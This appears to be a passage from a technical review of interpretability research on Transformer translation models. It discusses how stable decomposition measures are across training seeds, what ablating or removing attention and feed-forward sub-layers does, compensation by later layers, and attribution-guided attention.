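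The p-values could be too low or too high, because every model appears in five of the 15 pairs and the distances are therefore not independent. A single unusual Russian model, for example, would make two of the three Russian distances large. Shuffling the labels of the models instead of the distances would allow for this, and ecologists often compare tables of distances this way. But there are only 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so the p-value could not fall below 0.05, however similar the Russian models were. With five models in each of two groups, there would be 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.004.

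### Is the geometry specific to each model?

Mickus and Vázquez conclude that geometry reflects the individual model more than the computation for a particular sentence, and that similar training need not lead to similar vector spaces. The token-wise results reasonably support the second claim, although a high p-value in such a small test means only that the test did not detect similarity. Most of the sub-layer-wise results are evidence against the claim. The researchers acknowledge this and say they would have rejected stability across seeds much more firmly if they had looked only at the token-wise sum.

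The first claim has less support. Testing it would require comparing how much a term's score varies between sentences in one model and how much it varies between models. The experiments measure correlations and distances between curves, which don't provide this comparison.

Several features of the design make it hard to generalize in either direction:

- There were only three seeds, all for one language pair. The other models had one run each, so we don't know how much a second multilingual run would have differed from the first.
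- The test set had only one direction, Russian to English, which all six models had learned. Models trained on different data may have looked alike partly for this reason. A test on Polish or Hindi could have separated them more clearly.
- The norm ratio and the cosine are crude summaries. In a post-norm decoder, the norm ratio can also magnify small differences between runs. If the standard deviations in one run were 5% higher at all 18 normalizations and the gains were equal, its input term would be less than half as long ($1/1.05^{18} = 0.42$), while the last feed-forward output would be only 5% shorter.

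None of the models met its stopping criterion within the 72 hours, so the curves may end before the geometry has settled. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because a model can be close to its best quality long before it meets the criterion. Marian checked the models every 5,000 steps and was set to stop only after 150 checks without improvement, which would take at least 750,000 steps.

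I would not read these results as showing that every run has its own geometry.

A norm ratio or cosine from one trained model is weak evidence about translation models in general, because the result of such a comparison can depend on the seed and on the decomposition. This also applies to any study of a single released model, such as the measurements of attention in NLLB-200.

### Other evidence from repeated training

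No one appears to have directly replicated the 2023 experiment, but other researchers have compared seeds in different ways. Before these decompositions were introduced, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that, on average, 40% to 60% of the most important interpretable units differed between seeds of the same model.

Ferrando and colleagues' alignment error rates for translation models varied little over five runs. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation models, however, the token that received surplus attention was not the same in every run.

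Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new training runs to the Pythia family at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. But the models often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question. Their agreement ended at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Classifiers trained on the models' vectors recovered grammatical and semantic information about equally well across seeds. This shows that the vectors contained the information, but not that the models stored it in the same way.

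Trott found that heads attending to the preceding token emerged after roughly 1,000 steps in every run, but not always in the same layer. In the smallest Pythia model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. If a head formed in a different layer, a sum over all layers, like $t$ or $s$, could stay much the same in a pre-norm model but would change in a post-norm model, because the head's output would go through a different number of normalizations.

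The largest comparison of individual heads is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each of the smaller variants and five for each of the 12-layer ones. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which suggests that different heads can add up to similar representations. However, the stability of the heads and of the residual stream was calculated with different similarity measures, so the size of the gap between them means little.

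Two training runs can learn similar representations even when their vectors look completely different. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and several seeds of a tiny model that checks whether brackets match. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features, on one seed and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second model's vectors worse than predicting their average would have. After a single rotation of the vectors, it worked almost as well as on the model it was trained on.

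A rotation can't explain the differences between the Russian models, though. If $R$ is a rotation matrix and two models differ only by $R$, every term $z$ becomes $Rz$ and the final vector $x$ becomes $Rx$. Then

$$(Rz)\cdot(Rx) = z\cdot x, \qquad \lVert Rz\rVert = \lVert z\rVert$$

so norm ratios, cosines and shares all stay the same. The Russian models must therefore differ in the relative lengths of their terms or the angles between them. McCann's bracket models also differ by more than a rotation. When McCann used one seed to predict how much each component mattered in the others, the correlation with the measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, even though these models shared their input and output weights.

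How similar two runs appear also depends on how coarse the measure is. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small language model's heads respond to different kinds of tokens, and finds the same large-scale structure in four seeds. The paper notes a tension between seeking such universality and detecting meaningful differences between seeds. Averages over 19,425 sentences raise the same problem, since two runs can have similar averages even when their terms for individual sentences differ.

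Training choices may also affect the variation. Bali and colleagues found that AdamW, an optimizer that steadily shrinks the weights during training, made heads in their deeper models clearly more similar across seeds and barely changed prediction quality. Mickus and Vázquez list no such weight decay in the settings for their translation models, so some of the differences between their Russian models might disappear with another optimizer.

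## What happens when a sub-layer is removed

A term's length and share describe a single run of the model. A component's effect is how much the output changes when that component is removed or altered, so measuring it takes a second run. Removing a sub-layer deletes the vector it added and also changes the input to every later sub-layer. Attention weights, feed-forward activations and standard deviations all change as a result, and so do the remaining terms.

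In the one-layer example, the cross-attention term $s$ contributed 1.75 of the 3 points by which *seen* led *eaten*. If we set the cross-attention output to zero and rerun the rest of the layer, the second normalization divides by 1 instead of 2. Two of the four feed-forward neurons switch off, and the feed-forward sub-layer outputs $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 3, -1, -3)$. The last normalization divides by 1.58, which gives a final vector of $(1.26, 0.63, -1.26, -0.63)$.

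| Term | Lead of *seen* before | Lead after removing cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| $t$ | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| $s$ | 1.75 | 0 |
| $f$ | 0.50 | 2.53 |
| Total | 3.00 | 4.43 |

Subtracting $s$ from the old sum would predict a lead of 1.25, but the lead actually rises to 4.43. To see why, let $w$ be the row for *seen* minus the row for *eaten*, $z_m$ the old terms and $z_m'$ the new ones. Removing term $k$ lowers the lead by

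$$w\cdot x - w\cdot x' = w\cdot z_k + \sum_{m\neq k} w\cdot (z_m - z_m')$$

The decomposition gives only the first part, which is 1.75 here. We have to run the model again to find the second part, which is −3.18.

### Cutting parts out of a trained translation model

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the outputs of attention heads to zero in a large English-French Transformer with 16 heads per attention sub-layer and a BLEU score of 36.05. Removing a single head usually made little difference. Only eight of the 96 encoder self-attention heads changed the score significantly when removed, and four of those removals raised it.

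They then reduced one attention sub-layer at a time to its single best head. In decoder self-attention, this never lowered BLEU by more than 0.04. In cross-attention, the drop was at most 0.24 for each of the lowest four layers, but 1.55 for the fifth and 13.56 for the sixth. When they removed heads from all layers of one attention type, translation broke down once more than 60% of the cross-attention heads were gone. With only 20% of the heads left in encoder or decoder self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU.

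To choose which heads to remove, Michel and colleagues used an estimate of each head's effect:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\, o_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_h} \right|$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss. Like the share, this measure uses a dot product with the head's output, but with the gradient of the loss instead of the final vector. The gradient includes the head's influence through later layers, which the share leaves out, but it is accurate only for small changes.

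Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, removed one whole sub-layer at a time from base-size English-German and English-French models. Decoder feed-forward sub-layers mattered most and decoder self-attention least. Cross-attention mattered more in the upper layers, which agrees with the results for single heads. The same general pattern appeared with three random seeds, in deeper and wider models, and in a model trained to cope with missing sub-layers by having them randomly dropped. The effects of removal may therefore be more stable across training runs than norm ratios and cosines are, though this comparison is only between broad patterns.

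Wang and Tu capped each loss at 10% of the full model's BLEU, or about 2.8 points for English-German, so a sub-layer whose removal lowers BLEU by three points gets the same score as one whose removal ruins the translation.

Removing one sub-layer at a time can also miss redundancy. If two sub-layers do the same job, removing only one may do no harm, but removing both does. In Wang and Tu's models, removing three or four of the least important sub-layers at once did not lower BLEU, but removing more did significant damage. Models trained with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had more dispensable sub-layers, while models trained on more data had fewer.

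They also compared each sub-layer's output with the model's final output, using a form of canonical correlation. In the English-German model, the similarity averaged 0.54 for the seven most important sub-layers and 0.42 for the seven least important. This suggests that sub-layers whose outputs resemble the final output tend to matter more. But position may explain part of the difference, since important decoder sub-layers are often near the top, where they add to a nearly final vector.

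### Training without a sub-layer

Cutting a sub-layer out of a trained model shows whether that model depends on it. Training a model without the sub-layer shows whether the rest of the network can learn to do its work. Yang and colleagues did the second for three language pairs, with these BLEU scores:

| Decoder | English-German | English-Chinese | English-French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.45 | 32.24 | 40.39 |
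| Cross-attention before self-attention | 27.61 | 33.62 | 40.89 |
| No self-attention | 22.76 | 30.06 | 37.56 |
| No feed-forward sub-layers | 27.29 | 33.15 | 40.07 |

Dropping self-attention did the most damage. In the English-German model it also raised the alignment error rate of cross-attention from 37% to 54%. Self-attention is the only route between positions in the decoder, so without it the vector at *have* contains the word itself, its position and whatever cross-attention adds from the German, but nothing from *I*. If a sentence contains *the* twice, only position distinguishes the two when cross-attention is used to find the next noun. Surprisingly, such a decoder still reaches 22.76 BLEU.

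Swapping the order of self-attention and cross-attention did not reduce translation quality. In a post-norm decoder, the swap changes how many normalizations each sub-layer's output goes through, so the relative lengths of $t$ and $s$ could change without any loss of quality.

The feed-forward sub-layers are the decoder's largest, yet removing all six lowered BLEU by only 0.16 for German and 0.32 for French, and raised it by 0.91 for Chinese. Human raters scored 100 English-Chinese translations on a five-point scale and found practically no difference in fluency (4.01 without the sub-layers, 4.00 with them) or accuracy of meaning (3.87 and 3.86). In larger models, removing the sub-layers lowered BLEU by 0.46 for German, 0.13 for Chinese and 0.29 for French. Yang and colleagues used training settings chosen for the standard model, so better settings might have reduced these losses.

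*One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) confirms the result with 296 million English-German sentence pairs and a model of 228 million parameters:

| Feed-forward sub-layers | BLEU | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| In encoder and decoder | 35.6 | 228 |
| In the encoder only | 35.2 | 178 |
| In the decoder only | 34.7 | 178 |
| None | 33.5 | 127 |

The two middle models are the same size, so the number of parameters can't explain why the encoder's feed-forward sub-layers are more useful. The researchers then removed all the decoder's feed-forward sub-layers and had the encoder's layers share one very wide feed-forward network. This model had as many parameters as the original, scored 36.5 and translated about 24% faster. Its decoder has no feed-forward term. The wide network's output can reach the decoder's final vector only through cross-attention, so it counts towards $s$.

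Removing the decoder's feed-forward sub-layers also changed its representations little. The researchers compared models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotations of the vectors. They scaled the scores so that 100% was the average similarity between the standard model and two copies retrained with different seeds. The decoder without feed-forward sub-layers scored 96%. It scored lower, at 87%, on a second measure, which compares each sentence's nearest neighbours in the two models. The other sub-layers had apparently learned to produce much of what the feed-forward term would have supplied.

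Training can compensate for parts that learn nothing. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) reports that translation models lost only 1.1% to 2% of their BLEU score when the embeddings, the attention matrices or the feed-forward matrices kept their random initial values throughout training. A model with random feed-forward matrices still has a term $f$, and we couldn't tell from the length of $f$ alone that those matrices had learned nothing.

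### Why the two kinds of removal disagree

Wang and Tu found that decoder feed-forward sub-layers were the most important and decoder self-attention the least, while Yang and colleagues found almost the reverse. Both studies date from 2020, used base-size Transformers and shared a co-author, Zhaopeng Tu.

The results are compatible because the experiments differ in whether the model can adapt and in how much the researchers removed. A trained decoder's upper layers and output matrix have learned to work with vectors that include feed-forward outputs, and they may fail when those outputs are removed. In a model that never had them, the remaining sub-layers learn to work without them. Wang and Tu removed self-attention from one layer, leaving five others that could still bring in words from the prefix. Yang and colleagues removed it from every layer, so the decoder could not learn to bring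 in those words through self-attention.

A sub-layer's effect in a trained model can still help predict whether a new model needs it. The seven sub-layers that Wang and Tu ranked as least important were all in the decoder. A model trained from scratch without them scored 27.60 for English-German, compared with 27.56 for the standard model and 27.31 for an equally small model with a four-layer decoder. The corresponding scores for English-French were 40.40, 40.75 and 40.12.

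Studies that retrain models do not all agree. According to Wang and Tu, Tobias Domhan also retrained models without particular components in 2018, and found that both cross-attention and feed-forward sub-layers were key. The conclusion that decoders hardly need feed-forward sub-layers therefore rests on the two later studies, which covered several languages and model sizes.

### How much text each sub-layer's output contains

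Yang and colleagues had a reason to expect that the feed-forward sub-layers could go. They had used their small extra decoder to recover the source or target sentence from each sub-layer's vectors. The results changed with depth:

- The target sentence became easier to recover from one layer to the next.
- The source sentence became easier to recover in the lower layers and harder again near the top. For German and Chinese, the turning point in the cross-attention outputs was the third or fourth layer.
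- Cross-attention outputs changed direction first, and the stream followed.

The word alignments suggest that this happens because the lower layers collect context from the whole sentence, while the upper ones select the words to translate next. Cross-attention in the lower layers covered many source words but aligned them poorly with the translation. In the English-German model, alignment was best in the fifth layer, with an error rate below 40%.

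The stream contained about as much source and target text before the feed-forward sub-layer as after it, if not more, which fits the finding that a decoder can learn to do without the sub-layer. Self-attention also barely changed how much text the extra decoder could recover, but removing it did serious damage. The extra decoder reads the vectors at all positions together. If self-attention copies information about *I* to the position of *have*, the total stays about the same, even though the model can now use that information to choose the next word. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses changes in how information is distributed. The amount of recoverable information is therefore no better than a term's length for judging a sub-layer's effect.

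### Interpreting a large feed-forward term

The removal experiments suggest that a trained decoder with feed-forward sub-layers relies on them, but other decoders reach nearly the same quality with no feed-forward term $f$ at all. In BERT, $f$ has a share of 0.4 or more at most layers. A similarly large share in a translation decoder would not be enough to show that feed-forward sub-layers do most of the translating.

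Part of this reliance may be on an offset that the feed-forward sub-layer adds in similar form to every vector, and that later sub-layers adapted to during training. Setting the sub-layer's output to zero removes this offset along with any information about the sentence, so later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. BERT's output layer has the same problem when the bias term is missing. Replacing the output with its average over many sentences could separate the two effects, because the average keeps the offset. Wang and Tu used only zeros, so we don't know how much of the damage came from losing the offset.

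A gentler test than deletion moved a sub-layer's weights back towards their initial values and measured how far they could go before BLEU fell by 0.5. The two tests mostly agreed, except on the decoder's bottom feed-forward sub-layers. Deleting their outputs did great damage, but their weights could move a long way back before BLEU fell by 0.5. The model evidently needs some output from these sub-layers, but not exactly the output they learned to produce.

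### Compensation by later layers

Even without retraining, later layers can make up for part of what is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model to complete factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the predicted word's score with the final normalization fixed, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is how much the score changes when they replace that output with the layer's output on another prompt.

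They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because replacing an output should also disrupt the layers that use it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures correlated poorly. In one example, after they replaced the attention output in layer 18, the attention output in layer 20 raised the predicted word's score much more than before, and several later feed-forward sub-layers lowered it less. Together these changes made up for only part of the loss.

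Dropout forces a network to cope with missing parts, but it cannot explain McGrath and colleagues' findings, because their model was trained without it. Wang and Tu's results suggest that dropout may still encourage redundancy in translation models.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation by later layers is a side effect of opposition that existed before the ablation, rather than the work of backups that switch on when something fails. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the signal of the opposite statement), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict.

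A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. The contributions instead followed roughly straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the main signal in the normal run and opposes it less as the signal fades. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. However, the researchers selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth, so 52 out of 68 does not show how common such opposition is in general.

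This explanation connects compensation to cancellation between terms. A similar case occurs in GELU-4L, where later heads erased most of an early head's output because they had read it. Removing the early head would also stop the erasure, so the total effect would be smaller than one would expect from the early head's own term. A decomposition of the original run can reveal such opposing terms, but only an intervention shows whether one depends on the other.

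Rescaling seems to explain little of the compensation in these models. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of it to normalization. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 Small by removing a set of attention heads while holding every normalization at its original mean and standard deviation. The backup heads remained and became easier to distinguish from other components, with the AUC rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

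All these experiments used decoder-only language models. Rescaling could matter more in a post-norm translation decoder, which normalizes the stream itself 18 times. In the one-layer example above, rescaling more than doubles the length of the input term when cross-attention is removed.

### Guiding attention with attribution scores

Instead of removing something, one can give a model an attribution method's results and see whether they help it. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used eight methods to score how much each source token contributed to each target token in a trained teacher model. They then combined these scores with the attention scores of a new student model, before the softmax, both in training and in testing. Each student trained on 220,000 sentence pairs. The table gives BLEU scores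 with a teacher from the Marian family:

| Source language (into English) | No guidance | Best with encoder guidance | Best with cross-attention guidance | Worst with cross-attention guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.8 | 45.8 | 28.6 | 15.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 55.8 | 31.7 | 16.6 |
| Arabic | 40.7 | 68.7 | 42.9 | 13.7 |

With this teacher, every method helped in the encoder, and attention weights and Value Zeroing helped most. In cross-attention, most combinations lowered the students' results. Random attribution scores lowered them by two to three points, so the gains depended on what the attribution scores contained.

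Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the scores on the human reference translation and supplied them at test time, so the students received clues about the sentence they had to produce. The large gains therefore do not mean that the students became much better translators, and the researchers use BLEU only to compare attribution methods. Guidance in the encoder is also hard to interpret, because the scores link source tokens to target tokens, while encoder self-attention links source tokens to each other.

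They suspect that guidance fails in cross-attention because the student's output departs from the reference. If the student writes one extra word, every later set of scores is applied at the wrong step and directs attention to the wrong source words. Forced decoding could test this because it keeps the prefix aligned with the scores. Until someone runs that test, the poor results in cross-attention are weak evidence that the attribution scores are wrong.

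### Attention heads in context-aware translation

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) changed single attention heads in language models that use preceding sentences to translate. To translate *it* into German, for example, a model has to find the noun that *it* refers to, because the German pronoun depends on that noun's gender. The researchers set a head's attention from one word to another to a chosen value and measured how often the model preferred the correct translation.

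Maka and colleagues' method distinguishes whether a head attends strongly to the relevant word, whether the model depends on that attention, and whether increasing it improves the translation. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a model for European languages, one head attended strongly from the translated pronoun to the pronoun in the source. Reducing this attention almost to zero did not change accuracy significantly, and neither did increasing it. The researchers suggest that other heads perform the same function. Some heads that normally attended only weakly to the relevant word improved accuracy when forced to attend to it.

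Testing every head this way takes a lot of computation, so they used gradients to select the most promising 3% of combinations of heads and word pairs. The gradients were useful only when averaged over many examples. For a single example, the gradient could change sign as the attention value changed, so it did not reliably predict the effect of a large change.

These experiments also show that BLEU can miss changes in pronoun accuracy. After further training made one head attend to the relevant noun, accuracy on German pronouns rose by 2.7 percentage points from 83.1%, while BLEU on general text fell slightly, from 21.41 to 21.33. A decoder without feed-forward sub-layers could likewise match the standard decoder in BLEU but translate pronouns noticeably worse.
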